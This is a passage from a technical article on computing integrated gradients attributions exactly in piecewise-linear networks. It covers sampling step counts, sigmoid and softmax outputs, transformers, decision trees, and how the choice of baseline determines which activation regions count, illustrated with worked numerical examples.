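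The standard versions of InceptionV3 and ResNet use batch normalisation, which is affine after training, so their logits are piecewise linear. Swain and Singhi argue that ExactLine cannot handle these networks because they use operations such as layer normalisation and attention, but that is true of transformers, not of these two models. Sotoudeh and Thakur note in their SyReNN paper that nearly all the leading image classifiers then supplied with PyTorch were piecewise linear. The other objection, that exact IG can take too many gradients, is sound.

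*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) reports the most striking reduction in samples, though for a different attribution method. This method multiplies each gradient on the path by the slope of the output at that point, so stretches where the output is flat contribute nothing. Its adaptive sampling places samples in proportion to the growth of the logit. In one example, it placed 31 of 50 samples in the first fifth of the path, where the logit rose from 0 to 7.2. Fifty samples placed this way matched the quality of 600 evenly spaced ones.

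For ordinary IG, Walker and colleagues report that the effect is minor. IG weights every stretch of the path by its length, even where the output is flat, so removing samples from flat stretches can miss real contributions. As written, their rule also divides by f(x) − f(x'), which is zero for the worked network.

ReLU networks allow a more reliable kind of uneven sampling. A cell whose two ends have the same activation pattern contains no crossing, so the sum over it is exact. Only cells whose ends have different patterns need to be halved repeatedly. Starting from five cells in the worked network, ten rounds of halving take about 40 forward passes and narrow all four crossings to cells of width 1/5,120. The bound on the left sum's error in IG₁ falls from 1.2 to about 0.001. The 1/m rate no longer applies to samples placed this way. But the method only helps when crossings are few. With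 14,000 segments and a few hundred samples, nearly every cell contains a crossing, and one might as well run ExactLine.

### Step counts in current use

Papers from 2026 use between ten and about two thousand samples. At the low end, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, use a ten-step right sum to score the connections inside language models and find the parts that carry a change in behaviour. More steps would take a lot of computation, because there are up to 195,865 connections to score. The paper then tests the selected connections directly by resetting all the others and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, so its conclusion does not depend on each score being accurate.

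| Work | Model | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters | 10 |
| Feng and colleagues | Graph networks | 50 |
| Liu and colleagues | ReLU network for handwritten digits | 64 |
| Liu and colleagues | Vision transformer | 512 |
| Achara and colleagues | Classifier built on a 3-billion-parameter language model | 512 or 2,048 |

Only the digit classifier is certain to be a ReLU network of the kind treated so far. To justify using 64 steps for it, Liu and colleagues measured the completeness gap and also compared each chain's contribution at 64 steps with its value at 512. They found that the typical difference was at least 100 times smaller than the typical contribution, and that on most images more than 90% of the top-ranked chains were the same at both step counts. For the vision transformer they relied on the gap, which for one class of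 images fell from 1.8% of the change in output at 128 steps to 0.9% at 256 and 0.2% at 512.

Achara and colleagues used more points on harder paths. For one question they averaged IG over 128 baselines, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This required 73,216 gradients, compared with 262,144 if they had used 2,048 points for every baseline. They checked the gap for each baseline separately, so that a surplus on one path could not offset a shortfall on another.

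Many users accept the default number of sample points. Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, used 50 Gauss–Legendre points by default in its 2025 release, and the Alibi library has the same default. For the CIFAR-10 networks tested in 2019, even the trapezoidal rule needed an average of at least 92 samples to come within 5% of the exact attributions. Fifty Gauss–Legendre points, which are spaced more widely in the middle of the path, would probably not have been that accurate.

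## Probabilities, smooth activations and other models

The exact sum applies to logits, but people often want to explain a probability. Sotoudeh and Thakur define IG for a network whose output lies between 0 and 1. Applying a sigmoid or softmax to the logits does not move the crossings, but the gradient then varies between them.

### One logit and a sigmoid

A classifier with two classes often has a single logit z and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid, s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). On segment r the logit has a constant gradient w and moves at a steady rate from zᵣ to zᵣ₊₁. By the chain rule, the partial derivative of the probability is wᵢ s′(z). If feature i changes by Δxᵢ on the segment, its contribution there is wᵢ Δxᵢ times the average of s′(z). Because z moves steadily, this average is the change in s divided by the change in z:

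contribution of segment r to IGᵢ = wᵢ Δxᵢ [s(zᵣ₊₁) − s(zᵣ)] / (zᵣ₊₁ − zᵣ)

The products wᵢ Δxᵢ add up to zᵣ₊₁ − zᵣ, which cancels the denominator, so the contributions on each segment add up to the change in probability on that segment. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) uses the one-segment case, a smooth function H of a single linear score, to bound how much attributions can change when the input changes slightly.

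If the two logits are equal, the fraction becomes 0/0 and its limit is s′(zᵣ). The contributions can still be nonzero. In the earlier example ReLU(x₁ − 0.3) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.3), the logit stays at 0 and s′(0) = 1/4, so the attributions of (0.7, −0.7) become (0.175, −0.175) for the probability. When the two logits are almost equal, the subtraction loses precision, and s′ at their midpoint is safer.

We can treat the worked network's output as a logit. It falls from 1 to 0 on the first segment and rises back to 1 on the last, so the probability changes by s(1) − s(0) = 0.231 on each. The first segment contributes (−0.231, 0) and the last (0.154, 0.077), so IG for the probability is (−0.077, 0.077). This is the logit's IG times 0.231, because both segments cover the same range of logits.

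Usually the factor differs between segments, and then the probability can rank the features differently from the logit. Take

z = 6 ReLU(x₁) − 6 ReLU(x₁ − 1/2) + 8 ReLU(x₂ − 1/2)

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). On the first half of the path x₁ raises the logit from 0 to 3, and on the second half x₂ raises it from 3 to 7. IG is (3, 4) for the logit but (0.453, 0.047) for the probability, which has already reached 0.95 when x₂ begins to matter. Using the gradient at each segment's midpoint, which is exact for a logit, would give x₂ only 0.027.

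### Softmax over many classes

A softmax gives class c the probability p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). With two classes this is the sigmoid of the difference between the logits, so the formula above still applies. With more classes, the gradient is

∇p_c = p_c Σₖ pₖ (w_c − wₖ)

where wₖ is the gradient of logit k. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the matching identity for heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a gradient method for convolutional networks. Each difference w_c − wₖ is constant on a segment, but its weight p_c pₖ is not. With two classes there is only one weight, and completeness determines its average. With more classes there are several, and completeness alone cannot determine them all. Their averages have no simple closed form in general and need numerical integration.

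This integration requires no extra passes through the network, because each logit changes linearly along the segment and its values at both ends are known. Let Aₖ be the average over the segment of the derivative of p_c with respect to zₖ. The segment's contribution to feature i's attribution is then Δxᵢ times the partial derivative of Σₖ Aₖzₖ with respect to xᵢ, with the Aₖ held fixed. This takes one backward pass per segment, the same as for a single logit.

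The integrand is now smooth, so high-order rules regain the advantage they lose at kinks. In *Decomposition and conformal mapping techniques for the quadrature of nearly singular integrals*, Mitchell, Natkin and colleagues (2022) quote the standard error bound for n-point Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which shrinks in proportion to ρ⁻²ⁿ. ρ is larger when the integrand's singularities in the complex plane are further from the interval.

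In the two-class case, each extra point reduces the error bound less when the segment is steep. The sigmoid's nearest singularities are at ±πi. If the logit difference runs from −1 to 1, ρ is about 6.4 and each extra point divides the bound by about 41. If it runs from −10 to 10, each extra point divides the bound by only 1.9. Mitchell and colleagues recommend splitting such an interval near the singularity. Splitting this one in the middle raises the factor to about 2.3 per point, counting the points in both halves.

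### Logits or probabilities

Logits are easier to integrate than probabilities, but their gradients can change while the probabilities stay the same. This happens when a quantity that depends on the input is added equally to every logit. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier by adding a term that depends on one corner of the last pooling layer. The altered network makes the same predictions, and its Grad-CAM heatmaps for the probabilities are unchanged, but those for the logits are badly distorted.

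*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) suggests that IG may be more robust on probabilities than on logits. The usual objection to probabilities is that their gradients vanish when the classifier is confident, but IG also uses gradients from the rest of the path. Attributing the difference between two logits also avoids the vulnerability, and it keeps the exact sum, because a term added to both logits cancels and the difference is still piecewise affine. The attributions then explain why the network scores one class higher than another, which is a narrower question than why it gives the first class a high probability.

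### Smooth activations

GELU and SiLU are smooth alternatives to ReLU. SiLU is z·s(z), and GELU replaces s(z) with the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) call smooth activations the design norm in modern architectures. Of the six image classifiers in their main comparison, four use GELU or SiLU, one mixes ReLU stages with attention, and only ResNet101 is piecewise linear.

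The slope of a smooth unit changes everywhere, so the path can't be cut into finitely many pieces with constant gradients. Sampling can converge quickly, but doesn't always. SiLU has the same singularities as the sigmoid, so for a single unit whose pre-activation runs from −10 to 10, each extra point in Gauss–Legendre quadrature reduces the error by at most the same factor of 1.9. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) studies replacing ReLU with softplus to make sampling converge faster. Its analysis is for Integrated Hessians, which apply IG twice to measure interactions between features. For a one-layer network with d features, it bounds the number of points needed for an error of ε by a multiple of dβ²/ε, where β is the sharpness of the softplus. A smaller β reduces the bound but changes the function and therefore its attributions.

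Networks with one hidden layer are an exception. Each unit's pre-activation is affine along the whole path, so the formula for a single linear score applies to each unit, and the results add. If unit j has input weights wⱼ, output weight aⱼ and activation H, and its pre-activation goes from z′ⱼ to zⱼ, then

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) Σⱼ aⱼ wⱼᵢ [H(zⱼ) − H(z′ⱼ)] / (zⱼ − z′ⱼ)

The formula is exact for GELU and SiLU. For ReLU, the fraction is the share of the path on which the unit is active. The formula fails with a second hidden layer of smooth units, because that layer's pre-activations do not change linearly along the path.

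### Attention and normalisation

Transformers would not be piecewise affine even if all their activations were ReLUs. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of value vectors. The weights are a softmax of scores, and each score is the dot product of a query and a key. Queries, keys and values are linear in the layer's input, so if the input moves in a straight line, the scores are quadratic in α. The layer then multiplies the softmax of these scores by values that also vary with α. Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation, which is the square root of a quadratic in α. A ReLU after either layer therefore has a pre-activation that curves with α and can cross zero several times, and ExactLine's linear interpolation would put the crossings in the wrong places.

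With a single token, the attention softmax has only one score, so the attention weight is always 1. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) uses this case to describe a transformer with piecewise-linear activations as a piecewise-affine map. The map is no longer piecewise affine if there is attention between tokens, or if the model uses normalisation whose scale is not held fixed.

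*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a matrix for each input that reproduces the model's output almost exactly, and tests this on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. It treats attention weights, normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each activation as constants during differentiation. Each matrix is specific to one input, so it changes along the path. It also differs from the gradient because of the terms held constant. For SiLU at z = 1, this procedure gives a slope of 0.731, while the true derivative is 0.928. Averaging these matrices along a path would therefore not give IG.

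Integrated gradients can still be computed exactly for a single ReLU block inside a transformer, with respect to the block's own input. The path is the straight line from the vector that enters the block when the model runs on the baseline to the vector that enters it when the model runs on the actual input. Any fixed weighted sum of the block's outputs is piecewise affine along this path. Most such blocks have one hidden layer, so each hidden unit switches at most once and the one-layer formula applies directly. The formula doesn't cover gated blocks, which multiply an activation by a second affine function.

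Each entry of the block's input vector receives an attribution, and the attributions sum to the change in the chosen output of the block. They do not measure the contributions of the words in the prompt or account for the change in the next-token probability. The straight path between block inputs is also artificial, because when the word embeddings move in a straight line, the input to a later block generally follows a curve.

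### Decision trees

Other models allow an exact calculation for different reasons. A tree has finitely many jumps, a polynomial has a finite degree, and a sum over layers needs only the values at its endpoints.

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and outputs a constant for each combination of answers. Its gradient is zero except at the splits, where it is undefined, so the segment formula would miss every change in the output. *TreeIG* (Hentschel, 2026) treats the derivative at a split as a Dirac impulse, a spike of zero width whose integral equals the jump in the output. IG is then the sum of the jumps at the splits the path crosses, and each jump is attributed to the feature the split tests. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) had already used this rule for isolated jumps in models that combine trees with smooth functions.

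Suppose a tree outputs 0 when x₁ is below 0.3. When x₁ is at least 0.3, it outputs 2 if x₂ is below 0.6 and 5 otherwise. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output jumps by 2 at α = 0.3, when x₁ crosses its threshold, and by 3 at α = 0.6, when x₂ crosses its threshold, so IG is (2, 3). If the threshold for x₂ were 0.2, x₂ would cross it while the output was still 0 regardless of x₂, and x₁ would get all 5.

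Ties matter more here than in a ReLU network, where moving the path slightly barely changes the attributions. For example, a tree might output 1 only when both features are at least 0.5. On the diagonal path both features reach their thresholds together, and shifting the path slightly gives attributions of either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Hentschel finds no canonical rule for ties and suggests averaging over the possible orders, which gives (1/2, 1/2).

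Sampling works very badly on trees. Hentschel trained a boosted ensemble, a sum of many small trees, to predict house prices, and estimated its gradients from the difference in output between two nearby points. Each estimate is zero unless a split lies between the points, in which case it is very large. The median completeness gap was 100% of the change in output with 20 samples, 445% with 200 and 86% with 1,000. The sum of jumps has no gap beyond rounding error.

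For classifiers, Hentschel applies the method to the raw score rather than the probability. The argument also holds for the probability, which is constant between splits and whose jumps form a finite sum. But each jump in probability depends on the outputs of all the trees at that point, so one could no longer process the trees separately.

### Polynomial networks

Feng and colleagues obtain an exact result by changing the model. Their graph network, PolyGIN, replaces ReLU with z + θz², where θ is learned, and normalisation with multiplication by learned constants. The output is then a polynomial in the input, and each block can double its degree. After L blocks the output has degree at most 2ᴸ and its gradient at most 2ᴸ − 1, so 2ᴸ⁻¹ Gauss–Legendre points integrate the gradient exactly. For a quadratic, such as the earlier example x₁² − x₂², the midpoint alone is enough and gives the correct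 attributions (1, −1).

A network with four blocks needs eight points, but one with ten would need 512. On five benchmarks, PolyGIN's accuracy was within one percentage point of that of an ordinary graph network of the same design, higher on one and lower on four. It trained for more epochs on three of the five, including eight times as many on one. The guarantee applies only to logits, because a softmax is not a polynomial. Feng and colleagues also exclude batch normalisation, although it would not raise the degree after training. The method cannot explain an existing ReLU network, since someone would have to train a polynomial one in its place.

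### Differences between transformer layers

*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides a predicted token's probability among the layers of a transformer instead of among input features. The method applies the model's final normalisation, output weights and softmax to the hidden vector after each of several chosen layers, skipping the remaining layers, to get a probability for the token at each chosen layer. The integration path runs in straight lines from a baseline vector through each of these hidden vectors in turn. Integrating the gradient along each line gives the difference between the probabilities at its two ends, and these differences add up to the total change.

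The same cancellation proves completeness for a ReLU network and needs no gradients. It works for any smooth readout because no layer's term has to be divided among the entries of the hidden vector. Dividing a term that way would require the integral again, and therefore sampling.

Each change in the readout probability is exact, and so is the total. These changes don't measure a layer's effect on the model's real output, because that effect also passes through the attention and feed-forward blocks above the layer, which the readout skips. Nguyen acknowledges this limitation and accepts it to get an exact sum.

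The terms also depend on which layers one chooses. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi, layer 12 receives 0.96 of the probability of the word "capital". But layer 12 is the earliest layer compared, so its term includes everything computed below it, and the word may have been readable at a much earlier layer. Nguyen proposes to test the method by checking whether the probability falls most when the layers it singles out are disabled, but has not yet reported results.

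## How the baseline decides which regions count

The baseline affects the finite sum by determining which regions the path visits, what share of the path lies in each, and the displacement x − x', which multiplies the average gradient. The worked network shows all three effects for the input (2, 1).

### Three baselines for one input

From the baseline (0, 0) the attributions are (−1/3, 1/3). The baseline (0, 1/2) gives the same output, 1, but its path is (2α, 1/2 + α/2). On this path h₁ turns on at α = 1/5, while the top unit is still on. The top unit turns off only at 1/3, h₂ turns off at 1/2, and the top unit turns back on at 3/5:

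| Segment | Length | Units on | Gradient | Adds to IG₁ | Adds to IG₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/5 | 1/5 | h₂, top | (−2, 0) | −4/5 | 0 |
| 1/5 to 1/3 | 2/15 | h₁, h₂, top | (−1, 1) | −4/15 | 1/15 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/6 | h₁, h₂ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 to 3/5 | 1/10 | h₁ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 3/5 to 1 | 2/5 | h₁, top | (1, 1) | 4/5 | 1/5 |

The path from (0, 0) doesn't enter the region in the second row, where f = x₂ − x₁, and instead crosses a region where only h₂ is on. Both paths cross the other four regions, but the regions' shares differ between the two paths.

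The baseline (2, 1/2) lies in the same activation region as the input. Regions are convex, so the whole path stays there and the gradient is (1, 1) throughout.

| Baseline | Output there | Regions visited | Average gradient | Displacement | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 5 | (−1/6, 1/3) | (2, 1) | (−1/3, 1/3) |
| (0, 1/2) | 1 | 5 | (−2/15, 8/15) | (2, 1/2) | (−4/15, 4/15) |
| (2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1/2) | (0, 1/2) |

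From the first row to the second, the second feature's average partial derivative rises by a factor of 1.6 and its displacement halves. Its attribution therefore falls by a fifth, even though more of the path now lies in regions where x₂ affects the output.

### How a crossing moves

A point on the path is (1 − α)x' + αx. If the baseline moves by a small vector δ, the point at position α moves by (1 − α)δ. Suppose a unit switches there and its pre-activation nearby is n · x + c. The move changes the pre-activation by (1 − α) n · δ, and the crossing has to shift along the path until the pre-activation is zero again:

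change in α ≈ −(1 − α) n · δ / (n · (x − x'))

Crossings close to the input hardly move because the factor 1 − α is small there. A crossing does not move at all if the baseline moves parallel to the unit's boundary, since n · δ is then zero. If the path itself is nearly parallel to the boundary, the denominator is small and the crossing can move far.

As the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (0, t), the crossings at 1/4 and 1/2 at first stay where they are, because their normals, (−2, 0) and (−1, 0), have no x₂ component. The other two crossings have the normal (1, 1), so they move: h₁'s crossing to (1 − t)/(3 − t) and the top unit's second crossing to (2 − t)/(3 − t).

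As long as the order of the crossings stays the same, the jump formula converts these movements into a change in the attribution:

change in IGᵢ ≈ −δᵢ × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ) − (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) Σₖ (change in αₖ) Δgᵢᵏ

The first term comes from the displacement and the second from the segment lengths. For the second feature at t = 0, the first term is −1/3 per unit of t. The top unit's second crossing moves by −1/9 per unit of t, which makes the second term +1/9, so IG₂ falls by 2/9 per unit of t.

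### When the list of regions changes

At t = 1/3, the path crosses the boundaries of h₁ and the top unit together at α = 1/4, at the corner (1/2, 1/2) where they meet. For smaller t, the top unit turns off before h₁ turns on. For larger t, h₁ turns on first, and the region with gradient (−1, 1) enters the sum. The top unit then turns off on the diagonal part of its boundary, at α = t/(1 + t).

The path meets another corner at t = 1, where the top unit's two crossings merge at α = 1/2 and disappear. For larger t, the path passes above the area where the output is zero. The baseline also reaches h₁'s boundary at t = 1, so the crossing at the start of the path disappears too. Just past t = 1, the path crosses only two of the five regions.

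In general, the list of regions changes when the path sweeps over a place where boundaries meet or when the baseline crosses a boundary. Regions cannot enter or leave the list at the input end of the path, because the input does not move.

The attributions don't jump at these points, since the path's length in a new region starts at zero. As t goes from 0 to 1, IG₂ falls from 1/3 to 1/4 at t = 1/3, rises to about 0.268 near t = 0.46, and then falls to 0. The baseline's output stays at 1, so completeness requires only that IG₁ be the negative of IG₂.

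When a path has thousands of crossings, many of them are very close together. On the largest of Sotoudeh and Thakur's CIFAR-10 networks, the average segment takes up about 1/14,000 of the path, so even a slight change to the baseline will probably change which regions the path passes through. This should usually have little effect on the attributions, because the path's segments in the added or removed regions are short.

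### Displacement without any change of region

The displacement from baseline to input can change the attributions even when the region and its gradient stay the same. The baselines (2, 1/2) and (3/2, 1) both lie in the input's region, and both give an output of 1/2. IG is (0, 1/2) from the first, which differs from the input only in feature 2, and (1/2, 0) from the second, which differs only in feature 1.

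With the baseline (0, 1), IG at (2, 1) is (0, 0). The gradient is (−1, 1) for the first half of the path and (1, 1) for the second, which averages to (0, 1). The first feature's contributions from the two halves are −1 and +1, so they cancel. The gradient with respect to x₂ is 1 along the whole path, but x₂ equals its baseline value, so its attribution is also zero.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. Even if a model correctly predicts a high risk, blood sugar gets no attribution with an all-zero baseline. Its attribution is the average gradient along the path times the difference between the input and the baseline, and that difference is zero whichever regions the path crosses. For the same reason, a black baseline cannot highlight the black parts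 of a killer whale.

A feature that has the same value at the baseline and the input still affects the other features' attributions, because its value determines where the path runs. If x₂ is 1 at both ends, moving x₁ from 0 to 2 gives x₁ an attribution of 0. If x₂ is 0 at both ends, the same move makes the output fall to 0 and stay there, so x₁ gets an attribution of −1.

### Networks without biases

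In a ReLU network with no biases, the path from an all-zero baseline stays in one region. For any α > 0, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). At the point αx the first layer's pre-activations are W₁(αx) = αW₁x, so its outputs are α times what they are at x. The next layer receives inputs scaled by α and has no bias to add, so its pre-activations scale by α too, and so on through the network. Scaling by a positive number never changes a sign. Every unit therefore has the same state at αx as at x, and the gradient is a constant w for all α from just above 0 to 1. Hence

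IGᵢ(x) = xᵢwᵢ

which is gradient × input. The proof needs every pre-activation to be non-zero at the input, since otherwise the whole ray could lie in a boundary. Max-pooling is harmless here, because scaling does not change which value in a window is largest. The output layer may keep its bias, which changes f(x) and f(0) equally and leaves the gradient alone.

Without its biases, the worked network is f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 2 ReLU(−x₁)). On the ray to (2, 1), the output is 3α, the gradient is (1, 1), and IG is (2, 1). The original network has the same gradient at the input, but its biases put four crossings on the path and change IG to (−1/3, 1/3).

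*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves more generally that if f(αx) = αᵏf(x) for positive α, then IG from zero is gradient × input divided by k. The division by k arises because the gradient at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x. The earlier polynomial x₁² − x₂² has k = 2. At (1, 1) its gradient × input is (2, −2), and dividing by 2 gives the correct attribution, (1, −1).

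They wanted attributions cheap enough to use during training. An attribution prior is a penalty that discourages a network from relying on certain features, and it needs fresh attributions at every training step. With ordinary IG that means many gradients per example. Without biases it takes one. Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases, and compared gradient × input with sampled IG in each:

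| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without biases | Difference from IG with biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The large differences in the networks with biases show how much the regions between the zero baseline and the image contribute. Hesse and colleagues attribute the small remaining differences to numerical approximation.

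They also tested the effect of lowering an image's contrast by multiplying it by a factor such as 0.3, which moves it along the ray towards the origin. AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply as the factor shrank. The version without biases was unaffected, as the proof predicts, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number cannot change their order.

The shortcut works only for the zero baseline. A path from a blurred image or another photograph is not a ray from the origin, so it can cross regions even in a network without biases. Hesse and colleagues also warn that, with the zero baseline, features close to zero will tend to get low scores. They advise checking how much accuracy each new model would lose before removing its biases.

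### Black, mean, blurred and sampled baselines

With a black baseline, every point on the path is a darker copy of the image. The path therefore crosses regions containing very dim images, where Swain and Singhi found that InceptionV3's gradients change fastest. Software often subtracts the average colour from an image before passing it to the network, in which case a vector of zeros represents that colour, not black.

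Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend the all-zero input as the one explicit reference for everything. They argue that people describe a picture by implicitly comparing it with an empty one, and that pixel values are measured from zero. They also point out that a black image is not neutral for the network, because an object detector given one still returns boxes and class scores. They treat those outputs as the reference values, since finding an input that produces a chosen output is very hard. This is consistent with completeness, which does not require f(x') to be zero.

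A mean baseline replaces black with an average colour or an average image. This shortens the path for most pixels, but the average of many inputs may resemble none of them. If the worked network's data formed two clusters, around (0, 0) and (2, 1), their mean would be (1, 1/2), in the area where the output is 0. IG from there to (2, 1) is (2/3, 1/3). The first feature's attribution changes sign because the path starts halfway along the original one and leaves out the fall in the output.

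A blurred baseline keeps the broad layout of the image and removes the detail, so the path passes through regions that contain progressively sharper versions of the image. Sturmfels and colleagues like this way of representing missing information, but point out that it favours fine detail. In a smooth area, each pixel is close to the average of its neighbours, so its displacement from the baseline is small.

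The maximum-distance baseline sets every pixel to whichever end of the valid range is further from its value in the image. Every displacement is then at least half the range, so no pixel is ignored because it matches the baseline. But the baseline resembles a harsh negative of the image, so it contains a lot of the information it is supposed to lack. Uniform noise avoids this, though some of its pixels will match the image by chance.

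If the baseline is a training example, the path starts in an activation region that contains training data, but it may not stay in such regions. An image halfway between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and unless the two photographs share an activation region, the path has to cross into others that may contain no training images. Training adjusts the network at the examples, so the gradients in these empty regions are largely a by-product of fitting the data elsewhere. IG still weights each region's gradient in proportion to the length of the path inside that region.

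A baseline far outside the data makes this worse. The point (−20, −10) lies on the extension of the worked network's original path. The stretch from there to (0, 0) is entirely in the region with gradient (−2, 0), so using this point as the baseline adds −40 to the first feature's attribution. IG becomes (−40.33, 0.33). The five original segments contribute the same amounts as before, but one outer region now dominates the result. The same happens on any line if the baseline is far enough away, because the line crosses finitely many region boundaries and nearly all of a long enough path lies beyond the last one.

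Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) say in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that when the baseline is far from the data, the attributions are mostly the accumulated gradient multiplied by the distance, and look much the same for both classes. In terms of activation regions, the long paths from such a baseline to the examples pass mostly through the same regions.

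### A comparison on ImageNet

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet images with the ResNet18 classifier. They used a score called DiffID, which is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. The insertion test adds pixels in order of attributed importance and tracks how quickly the classifier's confidence rises, while the deletion test removes them in the same order and tracks how quickly it falls.

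They scored ordinary IG alongside two methods that use curved paths. Guided IG changes the features with the smallest gradients first. Spectral IG, their own method, builds the image up from its broad structure to its fine detail.

| Method | Zero image | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

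For ordinary IG, the blurred baseline scored almost twice as high as the zero image. But each method had a different best baseline, and for Spectral IG it was the zero image. How well a baseline works therefore depends on the path, as we would expect if the score depends on which regions the path crosses.

The deletion test has to fill the removed pixels with something, so the score has its own baseline, which may suit some attributions better than others. Kim and colleagues explained softmax probabilities, for which the gradient varies within each region, and used 200 sampled gradients per path. The error bound for a sampled sum grows with the displacement, so numerical error may account for some of the zero image's disadvantage.

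No study appears to have compared baselines by the regions their paths visit. Kim and colleagues report only scores. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted segments only from a black baseline, and Özkan and Hirsch counted switches between pairs of real examples without computing attributions. It would be straightforward to run ExactLine from each baseline, record the activation patterns, and add up the lengths of the segments whose patterns occur on both paths. In the worked network, the regions common to the paths from (0, 0) and (0, 1/2) cover 11/12 of the first path and 13/15 of the second. One could also check which of the visited regions contain training examples, though in a large network very few may.

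### Averaging over baselines

If no single baseline is right, one can compute IG from many and average the results. The attributions then add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Written by region, the average is

IGᵢ = Σ_R gᵢ(R) × average of [(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × share of the path in R]

where R runs over every region that any of the paths visits. Displacement and share sit inside the same average, so a region can have a different weight for each feature.

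Averaging IG over several baselines can give a different result from computing IG with their mean as the baseline. Averaging over (0, 0) and (0, 1/2) gives (−0.3, 0.3). Their mean, (0, 1/4), gives (−0.273, 0.273), and its path misses the region with gradient (−1, 1).

Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to a pixel that equals its baseline value. Averaging over several baselines mostly fixes this, since a pixel is unlikely to match all of them, but it requires finding the region crossings along each path. Expected Gradients avoids this by taking one gradient per random draw, but a few draws cover few regions. When Hesse and colleagues used it for an attribution prior on medical records, it needed about 32 draws per example to match one gradient from a network without biases.

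Sturmfels and colleagues discuss baselines drawn from a Gaussian centred on the input. If the noise is small enough, almost every baseline falls in the input's own region, and each of these gives the same gradient times a random displacement. The displacements average to zero, except for pixels near the limits of the valid range, where the noise gets cut off. The average attribution therefore tends to zero, however steep the gradient is. Apart from the effect of the cut-off, only differences in gradient between regions can make the average nonzero.

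Baselines from the training data have a different problem. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, find that Expected Gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. This is probably at least partly because backgrounds differ from one photograph to the next, so background pixels have large displacements on most paths, which multiply any small gradients there.

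### Baselines sampled along one path

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, draw their baselines from the straight path itself. They pick a position s at random, start from x' + s(x − x'), and average the resulting attributions. This brings in no new regions, and it amounts to reweighting the old ones. A baseline at s keeps the part of the path after s and discards the rest. The gradient at α therefore counts only when s is below α, which happens with probability G(α), the cumulative distribution function of s:

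average IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫₀¹ G(α) ∂f/∂xᵢ (x' + α(x − x')) dα

In a ReLU network this is again a finite sum, with each segment's length replaced by the integral of G over that segment. If s is uniform, G(α) = α and the weight of segment r is (αᵣ₊₁² − αᵣ²)/2. For the worked network with baseline (0, 0), the first segment's weight drops from 1/4 to 1/32 and the last one's from 1/3 to 5/18. The attributions become (31/72, 5/18), or about (0.43, 0.28). The first feature's attribution changes from negative to positive because the early fall in the output now gets very little weight. The attributions sum to 17/24, which is f(x) minus the average output along the path.

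Kamalov and colleagues argue that the reweighting makes attributions more stable. They model the gradient as a smooth signal plus independent noise at every point, and show that uniform sampling cuts the variance of the attributions to a third. Simulations with three simple functions gave variance ratios between 0.334 and 0.339.

But the weights also shrink the signal. If the true gradient is constant, the attribution halves while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 1/√3 (about 0.58) of its original value, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the attribution. The method can help if the noisy stretches of the path lie near the baseline, where the weights are low. It doesn't help with blindness, because a feature that has the same value in the input and x' also has that value in every baseline on the path.

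### One baseline or many

The argument for a single baseline is that an attribution is a comparison, so someone has to choose what to compare with. Sarpong and Commey hold that attributions have meaning only relative to a stated reference, and that papers should report it. A loan applicant who asks why the bank refused may want a comparison with a typical successful applicant, which a black image or a row of zeros doesn't provide. *GANMEX* applies the same idea to image classifiers, using a generative network to produce baselines for questions such as "why this class and not that one?"

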